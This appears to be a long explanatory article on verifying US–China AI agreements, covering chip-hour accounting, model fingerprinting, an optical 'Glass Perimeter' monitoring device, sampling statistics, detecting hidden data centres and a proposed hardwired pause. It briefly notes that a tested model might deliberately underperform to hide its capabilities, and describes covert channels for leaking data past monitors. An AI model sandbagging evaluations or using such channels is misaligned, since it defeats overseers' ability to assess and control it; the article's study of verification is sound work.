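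The same 128 chips could still serve customers. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second and sent each token in a 200-byte package, the group would need only about 0.4 gigabits per second of bandwidth.

Scher and Thiergart think a bandwidth limit could be ready in under a year. It would take ordinary network equipment, cameras and site visits, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. But newer training methods exchange updates much less often, which could make the limit ineffective. A limit that allows enough bandwidth for text may also allow too little for video, which would hinder honest operators.

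Inspectors could also measure a site's electricity use and network activity from outside. If they relied on this alone, a government could easily fool them by slowing its training by, say, 20% to make it resemble ordinary use. The method would work better if inspectors saw the code once, confirmed that the chips were doing something permitted, and recorded the pattern of power and traffic. Afterwards they would only check that the pattern stayed the same, and would ask to see the code again if it changed. The MIRI researchers estimate that this method would take less than two years to develop.

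The most thorough approach is to account for the chips' time. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. A banned training run would need 3 million. If the operator can prove what the chips were doing for 5 million of those hours, only 2.2 million are unaccounted for, which is too few for the banned run.

So that inspectors can check its work, the operator of a declared data centre would keep a record of each job, including the code, the data and the copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would re-run short segments in a separate data centre that both governments trusted and check whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to five years to be ready. A data centre that both governments would trust with their secrets would be hard to set up.

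The accounting is also less exact than it looks. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run declared at 10²⁵ operations may have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator that falsely claimed to have repeated calculations could use a third of the computing for something else. Unexplained chip-hours also add up across sites. If ten sites each had 2.2 million, a government that could spread one training run across them would have far more than it needed.

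### Testing the right model

If an agreement required developers to test whether a model would help make biological weapons, a developer could test a harmless model and release a different one. Inspectors could guard against this with a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight in the model changes the fingerprint, but nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint. If the tested model and the model customers use have the same fingerprint, they are the same model.

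The fingerprint has to come from a machine that can't misreport what it is running. Some chips can set up a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that runs only approved code and signs a statement of what it ran. Parts of this technology are already on the market. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes existing tools that let a chip prove to outsiders that it is genuine and show them which code is running inside the sealed area.

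But Nvidia didn't design its version to resist advanced physical attacks, and the possible attacker here is a government that owns the building. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought a usable system was one to four years away. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their report still expected only minimal versions soon and warned that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

With a zero-knowledge proof, inspectors could confirm mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without seeing the model or having to trust the chip. But the best such methods are thousands of times slower than running the model, according to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a figure of hundreds of seconds per question for models with billions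 of weights, and proposes a check that takes less computation because it samples parts of the calculation instead of proving all of it. A 2026 prototype is reportedly much faster on a single chip, but according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, its developers call the results "alpha" and haven't published how long a proof takes to produce.

Inspectors could instead sit beside the developer's staff and watch the test. They would need enough access to confirm that the right model was being tested, which would again expose the developer's secrets.

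Developers also tend to adjust a model between testing and release, and even a small adjustment changes its fingerprint. They would have to test the model again or keep a tamper-proof record showing how little had changed.

A more basic problem is that a matching fingerprint shows only that the model took the test. The test may have missed the danger, or the model may have deliberately done badly, or been made to do badly by its developer, to hide what it could do. In MIRI's view, AI capabilities were still growing faster in 2026 than evaluators' ability to test them. Inspectors could therefore verify that China had kept a promise to test its models without learning whether those models were safe.

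### The Glass Perimeter

Several of these methods need a computer to examine secret data, so the two governments' fear of backdoors applies here too. A chip that both governments trusted would solve this, but nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. A hostile manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemistry of its silicon, without adding any visible parts.

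Naci Cankaya, who researches verification hardware, suggests abandoning the shared chip. In Cankaya's draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, each government uses its own electronics, and both have to trust only simple optical parts that they can take apart. The design is nicknamed "Glass Perimeter" because the boundary between the two sides is made of glass. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies the device that would sit on that boundary.

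In a Chinese data centre with American inspectors, it would work roughly like this:

1. All data enters and leaves through optical fibres. On each fibre a splitter, which contains no electronics, sends a copy of the light to an American computer inside the building.
2. The American computer calculates hashes of the traffic and sends only the hashes to Washington. Another splitter gives the Chinese operator a copy of everything it sends. The operator calculates the same hashes and can confirm that no secrets are leaving with them.
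3. The operator stores the original data on site, along with a list of what each piece was, such as an answer to a customer's question.
4. The Americans later choose pieces at random. The operator takes the stored data and the model that produced it into a sealed room in the data centre.
5. In that room, computers belonging to each side run the work again. They check whether the same answer comes out and whether the agreement allowed it. Only a short signed verdict leaves, over a fibre that both sides can watch.

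The hashes would expose any data the operator substituted later. If it used a banned model on Tuesday and handed over innocent data on Friday, the data wouldn't match Tuesday's hash. The operator also can't keep accurate records of only its permitted work, because it doesn't know which pieces the Americans will choose.

Either side might still try to hide messages in the light. The operator could send out forbidden results by varying the gaps between packets, or by writing them into parts of the packet labels that nobody normally reads. The boundary device therefore rewrites those labels and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. The American computer could leak Chinese secrets by making its laser flicker, so the operator's equipment receives the hashes and retransmits them. Another splitter lets the Americans confirm that the hashes haven't changed.

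Some labels have to contain random numbers, because predictable ones would make the network easy to hack. But whoever chose the numbers could hide a message in them. The design prevents this by having each side pick a number and lock it in before seeing the other's. Both sides then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. As long as one side picked at random, the other can't control the result.

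### What 300 clean checks prove

Inspectors can't re-run all the traffic, but a random sample is enough to put an upper limit on the share that breaks the rules. Suppose that share is *p*, and that checking a violation always detects it. The chance that *n* random checks all come back clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% of the traffic is illicit, 300 checks will all miss it only about 5% of the time. So after 300 clean checks, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the traffic breaks the rules. In general, the 95% upper limit after *n* clean checks is about 3/*n*.

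| Clean checks | Upper limit on violations, with 95% confidence | Chance of catching violations that make up 0.1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Over 99.9% |

The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre, just as a pollster needs about as many respondents in a large country as in a small one. At 300 checks a day, a government that kept breaking the rules in 0.1% of its traffic would have a 90% chance of being caught within eight days. In the invented figures used earlier for the detection threshold, 90% was enough to deter even a government that had no fear of AI and a great deal to gain. At sites the inspectors know about, a working system could therefore largely replace shared fear as a deterrent to this kind of cheating.

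However, even a small percentage of a data centre's requests can be a very large number. Cankaya's draft gives the example of 200,000 chips answering about 17 billion requests a day, of which one per cent is 170 million. If the only dangerous request were a single conversation about how to make a virus more contagious, 10,000 random checks would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of picking it. Inspectors could improve their odds by choosing suspicious items from the operator's list, or by searching the stored records again with better software, but a cheating operator's list would look innocent. Random checks are much better suited to large-scale violations, such as running an unapproved model for the whole army.

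More checks also mean more false alarms. An honest calculation can fail to match because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a computer's memory or because the software has a bug. If this happened once in 10,000 calculations, a site with 10,000 checks a day would produce about one false alarm a day. The draft calls for long testing to learn what innocent errors look like, and for an agreed procedure for revealing more and more data until the two sides can tell an error from a violation.

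Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room, and they wouldn't have to become fast, because inspectors need only a sample. On the draft's figures, 100 of the 200,000 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. A model 100 times larger might need ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs, or half a per cent of the fleet.

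### Training, leaks and secret work

Cankaya designed the system mainly for inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions. Each answer is a separate piece of work that a few machines can repeat. Training is harder to repeat because thousands of chips constantly exchange results and may work for a long time before saving a copy of the model. To check one moment in a training run, inspectors might have to take over the entire data centre and repeat the work from the last saved copy.

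Newer training methods split the chips into islands that train separately and exchange results only occasionally. Inspectors might be able to re-run the training of a single island, although nobody has shown that this would work. If it did, the same methods that threaten to defeat limits on the connections between chips would also help inspectors.

The boundary device is meant to keep the results of secret work from leaving the building, but it doesn't prevent the work itself. That is enough if the result is a trained model, which is a very large file, but a government might want only a yes-or-no answer, which is much smaller. Cankaya and colleagues accept that stopping every bit of data is probably hopeless, and would add separate checks on how busy the chips are. Cankaya's draft also suggests filling the chips' memory with random numbers and then testing whether the machines still hold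 them, which would leave no room for a hidden model. This check would take tens of minutes for the working memory of one group of chips, and hours for its drives.

The most serious leak is through the model's answers. Computers round decimals, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add the numbers, so an honest re-run may differ slightly from the original. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and an operator can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model out of the data centre in under three days.

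That worst case assumes that every chip is fully busy and the operator controls all the answers. The remedy is to make the calculations exactly repeatable. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that does this for one of its leading models, supposedly with little loss of speed. If that holds up, inspectors could insist on an exact match, which would mostly close the leak.

By comparison, an operator that used fake hardware failures as a code could send only about 1,000 bits a day. Data could also leave by radio or through power lines, so guards, cameras and shielding would have to protect the whole building. None of this equipment helps with data centres that the inspectors don't know about.

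### How soon inspections could start

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, give probably the most quotable answer. Their report, which Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025, rates rules on what data centres compute as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. It has three main findings:

- Many AI agreements could be verified without speculative advances in technology. Some need only existing hardware, while rules for data centres would need special equipment and a jointly verified data centre for confidential checks.
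- Some activities will probably stay out of reach. Detailed rules for AI in weapons are the main example, since no army wants a rival examining its drones.
- Research and policy work done now would make later agreements cheaper and less risky to verify.

The report reaches this fairly hopeful view despite deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss, and that better algorithms will quickly increase what a given number of chips can do. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. But the assumptions are pessimistic only about the difficulty of verification. Assuming "serious effort" from governments is generous, and the five years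 begin only when that effort does.

The table shows how ready each method is. The times, mostly from Scher and Thiergart, show how long the remaining work would take, so a method will be ready after that time only if the work is done.

| Method | Present state | Estimated time needed | How far physical access can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits, counts and cameras | Exist, with precedents in nuclear inspections | Under a year for counts | They consist of access |
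| Chips that report their location | Some chips have keys, but probably not secure ones | 2–4 years | Largely, through cameras and guarded gates |
| Limits on connections between chips | Proposed, using existing equipment | Under a year | Partly, since inspectors must check the cables anyway |
| Patterns of power and network use | Researchers have tested similar methods | Under 2 years | Partly, through a brief look at the code |
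| Re-running parts of a training run | Proposed | 1–5 years | Largely, if inspectors may read the code |
| Matching the tested model to the released one | Parts on sale, but not proven against states | 1–4 years | Partly, if inspectors watch the tests |
| Glass Perimeter boundary device | Simulated in software | A few months for a demonstration | Very little, and it needs a guarded building |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Early prototypes, mostly very slow | No firm estimate | Largely, through a sealed room for audits |

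The Glass Perimeter estimate covers a small team of engineers building a demonstration, which could be as small as one server behind one boundary device, and not a system ready for use between hostile states. The software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues point out that other engineers have built similar traffic-cleaning equipment that runs at full speed, and that financial regulators and armed forces already use many of the components. But nobody has put the parts together and asked professional hackers to break the resulting system.

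Inspections that rely on people could start sooner than most technical checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper based partly on 18 interviews with experts, describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering. According to the paper, a government could probably get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them, whereas the human ones need relatively little preparation.

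Suppose each layer had a 40% chance of catching a violation and the layers worked independently. The three human layers would catch it about 78% of the time, and all six layers about 95%. The real figures are unknown, and the human layers probably aren't independent, because a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

Scher and Thiergart think that a government that prioritised verification could have minimal versions of many technical methods within months and sturdier ones within a few years. If work on these methods began only after a catastrophe, the emergency deal that the Harris brothers expect would have to rely on visits, cameras, interviews and inspectors reading code. Each government would then have to show its rival far more secrets than if the equipment had been ready.

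## What could escape inspection

Checks at a declared data centre can catch only the cheating that happens there. A government that wanted to break an agreement could use an undeclared data centre or a military one closed to foreigners. It could also keep a training run too small to attract attention, look for algorithms that need less computing power, or use a permitted model for forbidden research. The sceptics base their case largely on these gaps.

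How serious these gaps in inspection are depends on what the agreement forbids. MIRI's draft treaty is a useful test because its limits are exact and strict.

### A thousand chips for a month

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only training methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval.

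The draft sets a tighter limit of 10²³ operations on further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Nobody could stop people from using the released models, but this limit is meant to prevent large improvements to them.

The draft would also require each country to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

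An H100 can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses as its standard. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so this estimate assumes each one averages about 400 trillion, or 4 × 10¹⁴. A run of 10²⁴ operations would then take 2.5 billion chip-seconds. A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so roughly 1,000 chips could finish the run in that time.

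Frontier companies use far more. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 chips would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in five months, roughly 500 times the MIRI limit. The true multiple is probably higher, because newer chips are faster than the H100. Anthropic's Claude models train and run on a cluster of about 500,000 Amazon chips, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). At about 500 watts each, those chips alone need about 250 megawatts.

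Inspectors enforcing a ban on surpassing Astra would therefore be looking for an enormous site, while those enforcing the MIRI limit might have to find one with less than 1% as many chips.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. The LessWrong post *AI breakout time* gives another reason. Today's models already help researchers build the next ones, so the more capable the models are when a pause begins, the faster a cheater could build a dangerous one. A high limit is easier to police, but it leaves less time to respond when somebody breaks it.

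A small violation also brings a small reward, at least at first. A government that secretly trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations would use less computing power than DeepSeek used for a model it released in 2024. The government would hardly gain a decisive lead, so in the threshold model even a modest chance of detection might deter it.

### Finding an undeclared data centre

The draft estimates how easily governments could find clusters of different sizes and sets deadlines for registering them. The times below assume the chips use less precise arithmetic, which makes them about two and a half times as fast as in the calculation above.

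| H100s or equivalent | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How hard to find | Deadline for registering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | About 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Perhaps quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
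| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Likely to be challenging | Year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, the deadlines roughly match the time a cheater would need to finish a banned run. Authorities are supposed to register a cluster of 1,000 chips by day 10, two days before it could finish such a run, so even a short delay could let the run finish first.

Satellites are best at detecting the largest sites. A data centre with more than 10,000 chips usually covers a lot of ground, has its own electrical substation and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. An H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a site with several hundred thousand needs as much electricity as a small city. The transmission lines supplying such a site are visible even in commercial satellite images. A site with 1,000 chips is much less distinctive.

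A government that could measure the electricity reaching a building could estimate how much computing went on inside. But Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that such rough measurements may reveal only large violations.

Purchase records are more useful for small sites. Customs data might show a country importing far more chips than its declared data centres needed, and banks could report unusual purchases. Fithian points out that businesses have a strong reason to report expensive computers to the tax authorities, since doing so saves them a lot of tax. Scher and colleagues rate supply records as very useful for international checks on clusters of every size they cover, down to 16 chips. A government running a secret project might not keep honest tax records, but it would probably have bought its chips from a seller that did.

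They give whistleblowers the same rating. Their draft would offer informants and their families asylum and cancel any contract that bound them to silence. They also consider paying informants but worry that this would look like bribing people to betray their country. Wasil and colleagues cite an American precedent in which three people received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch.

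Large secret projects are also more likely to be reported, because more people know about them. Suppose each person who knows about a secret data centre has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is about 63% if 1,000 people know and about 5% if 50 do.

Scher and colleagues grade detection in words rather than probabilities, so it is hard to say whether inspectors could meet a detection threshold as high as 90%. "Easy" presumably means at least 90%, but "unclear" could mean almost any probability.

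Military sites are a harder problem, because finding a building doesn't reveal what its computers are doing. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that governments may have many AI chips in sensitive military data centres and may refuse to let anyone track them. The MIRI draft partly accommodates this by permitting lighter checks at sensitive sites. It also allows short-notice inspections of suspected sites, but only if both Washington and Beijing approve.

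Barnett, who works at MIRI, points out that this would be a problem even if neither country had a secret programme, since each would still need to convince the other that it had none. A Chinese general who truthfully said that his computers only forecast the weather would have no easy way to prove it without letting Americans in.

### Chips that nobody has counted

Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. They don't explain how they arrived at this range, but even the low end is about as many chips as Fithian thinks were used to train Astra.

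That comparison overstates the danger a little. H100s are older chips, and the smuggled ones probably belong to many different owners. A government would have to gather a huge number of them in one place to train a leading model by ordinary methods, and the site would be large enough to find. But breaking the MIRI limit would take only about 1,000 of them, or 1% of the low estimate.

A nearly complete count of chips could therefore be good enough for one agreement and useless for another. Suppose inspectors have accounted for 99% of a country's 2 million chips. The missing 20,000 could complete about 20 runs of 10²⁴ operations every month, but would need more than two years to match the computation used for Astra.

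Fithian also says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. If so, a secret Chinese project on Astra's scale would use a noticeable share of the country's chips, and someone would have to account for their use.

Most of the world's AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, but Barnett warns that chips are spreading and that this may be almost impossible to reverse. He suggests that governments start tracking chips now, before any agreement exists. They could do this without obliging anyone to slow down, by requiring the next generation of chips to report their location at all times and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it.

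### When fewer chips are enough

All these estimates will become less reassuring as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Barnett cites estimates from three to 60.

Suppose matching Astra today would take 500,000 H100s working for a month. If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, it will take about 56,000 chips in two years, 6,000 in four and 700 in six. At the fastest rate in Barnett's range, it would take only about 140 in two years. Governments could probably find such a project for several years at the slower rate, but for only about one year at the faster rate.

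*Is a pause enforceable*, a post introducing a paper on verification called *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every policy of this kind may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police. As algorithms improve, more dangerous models can be trained below that size, so even equally good inspections would catch less of what matters.

Governments could respond by lowering the limits, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable, whether or not it could work.

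So their draft also restricts research into making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training it across many scattered sites, and building better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. An international body would decide which restricted projects to ban and which to only monitor.

A research ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips. The draft proposes interviews with AI researchers, checks on where they work and auditors inside high-risk organisations. The small number of experts would help. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. If 50 of those people suddenly left their jobs and stopped answering messages, a foreign intelligence agency might well notice. Inspectors of monitored training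 runs would also look for methods that weren't on the approved list, since a new one would suggest that somebody had done banned research.

Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might be enough to develop a different approach to AI. They also cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress. A government that kept such an idea secret could gain as much as if it had hidden several times more chips, and satellites could not detect it.

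### Permitted models doing forbidden research

Interviews with researchers would also be little use if AI models could do the research themselves. The MIRI draft lets countries keep running the models they already have, which makes the agreement much easier to join. The draft accepts this because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgement is now more than a year old, and Barnett reports that AI companies are racing to automate AI research.

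According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. If that model could do useful AI research, a government could break the research ban with too little equipment for most of the methods above to detect. Random checks at a declared data centre would probably miss a small amount of such work, and they wouldn't cover computers elsewhere.

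Governments could try to monitor all the hardware that can run dangerous models, including small clusters, but Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult. Deleting the models wouldn't solve the problem either, since nobody could verify the deletion. Barnett concludes that governments should agree to stop before anyone trains such a model.

An agreement signed this year would mostly have to stop people from training new models. If governments wait until models can do the work of good AI researchers, they will also have to control how people use existing models, which is much harder to check. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance.

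### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" to address the problem. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make *inference-only* chips, which would run existing models efficiently but be impractical for training. As older chips wore out or were retired, the world would gradually lose its ability to train frontier models. The researchers think the pause could last ten years or more.

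In Mint, Fithian and two co-authors argue that this is feasible because so few companies can make advanced chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, supplies the most advanced machines for printing them, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on mirrors from one German company. Fithian told Nautilus that China has probably come closest to building a complete supply chain of its own, but is still a long way off.

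One way to make an inference-only chip is to build a particular model's weights into the silicon. The Toronto company Taalas has done this with a small Meta model that has 8 billion weights. Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, but nobody had published independent tests when AI Central's *Hardwired* described it. The chip can load small add-ons that adjust the model, so even a hardwired model isn't completely fixed.

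*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that if two countries keep adding computing power during an ordinary pause, either could later cheat and overtake the frozen frontier more quickly. The gap between their models would be unchanged, but each would have less time to respond to the other's cheating. The proposal addresses this weakness by stopping factories from making training chips, so that the countries' computing power would shrink instead of growing.

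It would shrink slowly, however, and the chips already in use would remain a problem for years. The authors accept that governments would need a thorough count of them, strict monitoring of chip factories, and ways to check that the remaining training chips weren't training anything. Fithian says the tools for that last check are still in development. He thinks imperfect tools might be enough, because anyone who wanted to surpass Astra would have to misuse so many chips.

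Better algorithms could also undo much of the benefit. Suppose a government has a hidden stock of training chips, and a fifth of them fail each year. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, the remaining chips can do 2.4 times as much useful training as the whole stock could a year earlier. The hidden stock becomes less dangerous only if algorithms improve by less than 25% a year. The paper acknowledges that the length of the pause would depend partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

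The philosopher Wesley Holliday, another co-author, says that inference-only chips would stop an AI model, just like a human, from training its successor. But a model running on such chips could still suggest better algorithms, and someone with hidden training chips could use those algorithms. To last, a hardwired pause would therefore need something like MIRI's research restrictions.

Holliday says that the study considers only a case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other is pausing. The study therefore supports only the weak claim and does not show that sincerity is irrelevant.

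### Which limits could deter a government that isn't afraid?

The table compares five possible rules. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above, since nobody has measured these probabilities.

| Rule | What breaking it would take | Could detection reach about 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| Declare every data centre with more than 10,000 chips | A large site with a heavy power supply | Probably |
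| Train nothing beyond today's frontier | Hundreds of thousands of chips for months | Probably, until algorithms improve |
| Train nothing above 10²⁴ operations | About 1,000 chips for a month | Uncertain, and dependent on records and informants |
| Do no research on better algorithms | Possibly a few people with ordinary computers | Unlikely for small projects |
| Do no AI research with permitted models | A capable model and a few chips | Unlikely outside declared sites |

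The first two rules could probably deter even a government that thought fears of AI catastrophe were nonsense. Dodge and Hochberg's claim that nobody can verify limits on AI is too sweeping for these rules, but it is much closer to the truth for the last two, which a government would have a good chance of breaking undetected.

The second rule depends on the fourth. On the figures above, a project to match Astra would need fewer than 10,000 chips after about three and a half years if the requirement fell by a factor of three each year, or after about one year if it fell by a factor of 60. Inspectors could then no longer count on finding the project. The rule would stay enforceable for longer only if governments also held back research on algorithms, and inspectors are poorly placed to check whether they do.

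The MIRI draft partly addresses this. If new methods made smaller training runs dangerous, the head of its technical body could lower the limits immediately, but the lower limits would lapse after 30 days unless both Washington and Beijing agreed to keep them.

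## What inspection leaves to intent: signing, access, response and withdrawal

Keeping those lower limits would be a political decision. However good the inspectors are, each government still has to decide whether to sign an agreement, how much to let its rival see, what to do when inspectors report a violation, and whether to stay in. Rivals have faced all four decisions before, mostly over weapons.

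### Signing for reasons other than fear

Much discussion of arms control is about how rivals can prove compliance without helping each other's spies. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that the first question is why adversaries would negotiate at all.

Fear of catastrophe is only one possible reason for rivals to cooperate, and Bucknall and colleagues collect several others. The United States and Russia worked together on the International Space Station because each had skills the other could use. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Safer Soviet weapons were good for Americans too, and the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the bombs. Rivals may also want to stop other countries from challenging them.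 Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance from such challenges.

The desire to save money can be enough to make states sign an arms agreement. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, which were very expensive. The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, quote the British Admiralty's view that it would soon hear "from one source or another" if a rival started building a battleship. For more than a decade the great powers spent less on large warships, though they kept competing in other weapons.

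The Washington Naval Treaty ended because Japan's government came to want a larger navy more than the money the limits saved. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and was free of the limits two years later. Other governments could see what it was doing, but that didn't keep it in the treaty.

Motives for an AI agreement could fade in a similar way:

| Reason to sign | Past example | What could weaken it for AI |
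|---|---|---|
| Save money | Battleship limits, 1922 | AI earns so much that slowing down costs more than racing |
| Keep other countries behind | Superpower agreements in the Cold War | Other countries catch up anyway |
| Escape sanctions or export controls | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | China makes enough good chips itself |
| Make a rival's accidents less likely | American nuclear locks, early 1960s | Leaders decide that an accident is unlikely |

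The chip motive is probably the strongest for China today, but it may not last. In the earlier detection-threshold model, a government that didn't fear AI would gain 10 from cheating or lose 10 if caught. Deterring it required a 50% chance of detection. Suppose most of that loss came from losing access to American chips. If Chinese factories improved until the total loss fell to 2, the threshold would rise to 83%. An inspection system that was good enough when the two countries signed would then be inadequate, even if its chance of detecting cheating hadn't changed.

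Fear can fade too. If an agreement prevented disasters for ten years, a new generation of leaders might conclude that there had never been much danger.

### Access and the secrets it exposes

After signing, a government has to let its rival inspect. Coe and Vaynman start from a position close to the strong claim that verification can make sincerity irrelevant. If monitoring were good enough for a state to detect cheating at once and respond, they write, "there is no need for trust", and it wouldn't matter whether either side wanted to overturn the existing order.

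Coe and Vaynman then ask why states so rarely make such agreements. Military spending took about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016, and rivals could all be richer if they limited it together. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also see things that would help defeat the country they are inspecting. They think the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let inspectors go everywhere.

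In their model, one country might secretly build a weapon and the other tries to stop it. In each period the secret project has a probability λ of succeeding, and success becomes public immediately. If it doesn't succeed, inspectors detect it with probability τ. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first country has no reason to cheat as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λW − k.

S is the most the other country can offer in return for compliance, and the cheat would lose it if the agreement collapsed. W is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of one period's work on the weapon. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

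Suppose S is 20, W is 100 and k is 1. If the project has a 10% chance of success in each period, inspectors need a 39% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, they need a 94% chance. Better algorithms that sped up a secret AI project would therefore make the same agreement much harder to police.

That gives a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, because inspections reveal a country's weaknesses. If the inspecting country learned enough about them, it would rather exploit them than keep the agreement, and its rival, expecting this, wouldn't open up that far. If the maximum in the example corresponded to a 60% chance of detection, the two countries could agree on inspections for the slower project but not for the faster one, which would require more openness than is safe.

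When inspections reveal only whether a side is complying, the conflict disappears. An agreement is then always possible in the model, however tempting it would be to cheat.

Iraq repeatedly obstructed inspectors before the 2003 war, even though it had no banned weapons left and had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to see his palaces because they were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had something to hide.

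Beijing might reject an offer of strict inspection because it planned to cheat, or because it feared what else the inspectors would find. American officials would be wise to ask which sites it had refused to open, and why.

The problem is worse when the inspected site contains unrelated secrets, or when the banned activity looks like ordinary civilian work, because inspectors then have to look more closely. Between the world wars, governments could count battleships from a distance, but they couldn't tell how quickly a factory making airliners might switch to bombers. Inspections might have settled this, but Britain refused them, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it didn't want France to know.

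Counting the chips in a commercial data centre is more like counting battleships, while finding out what they are computing is more like inspecting the aircraft factory. The conflict between transparency and security would be worst where the same building served the public and the army. Harack and colleagues call this conflict the central political challenge for some AI agreements, and recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

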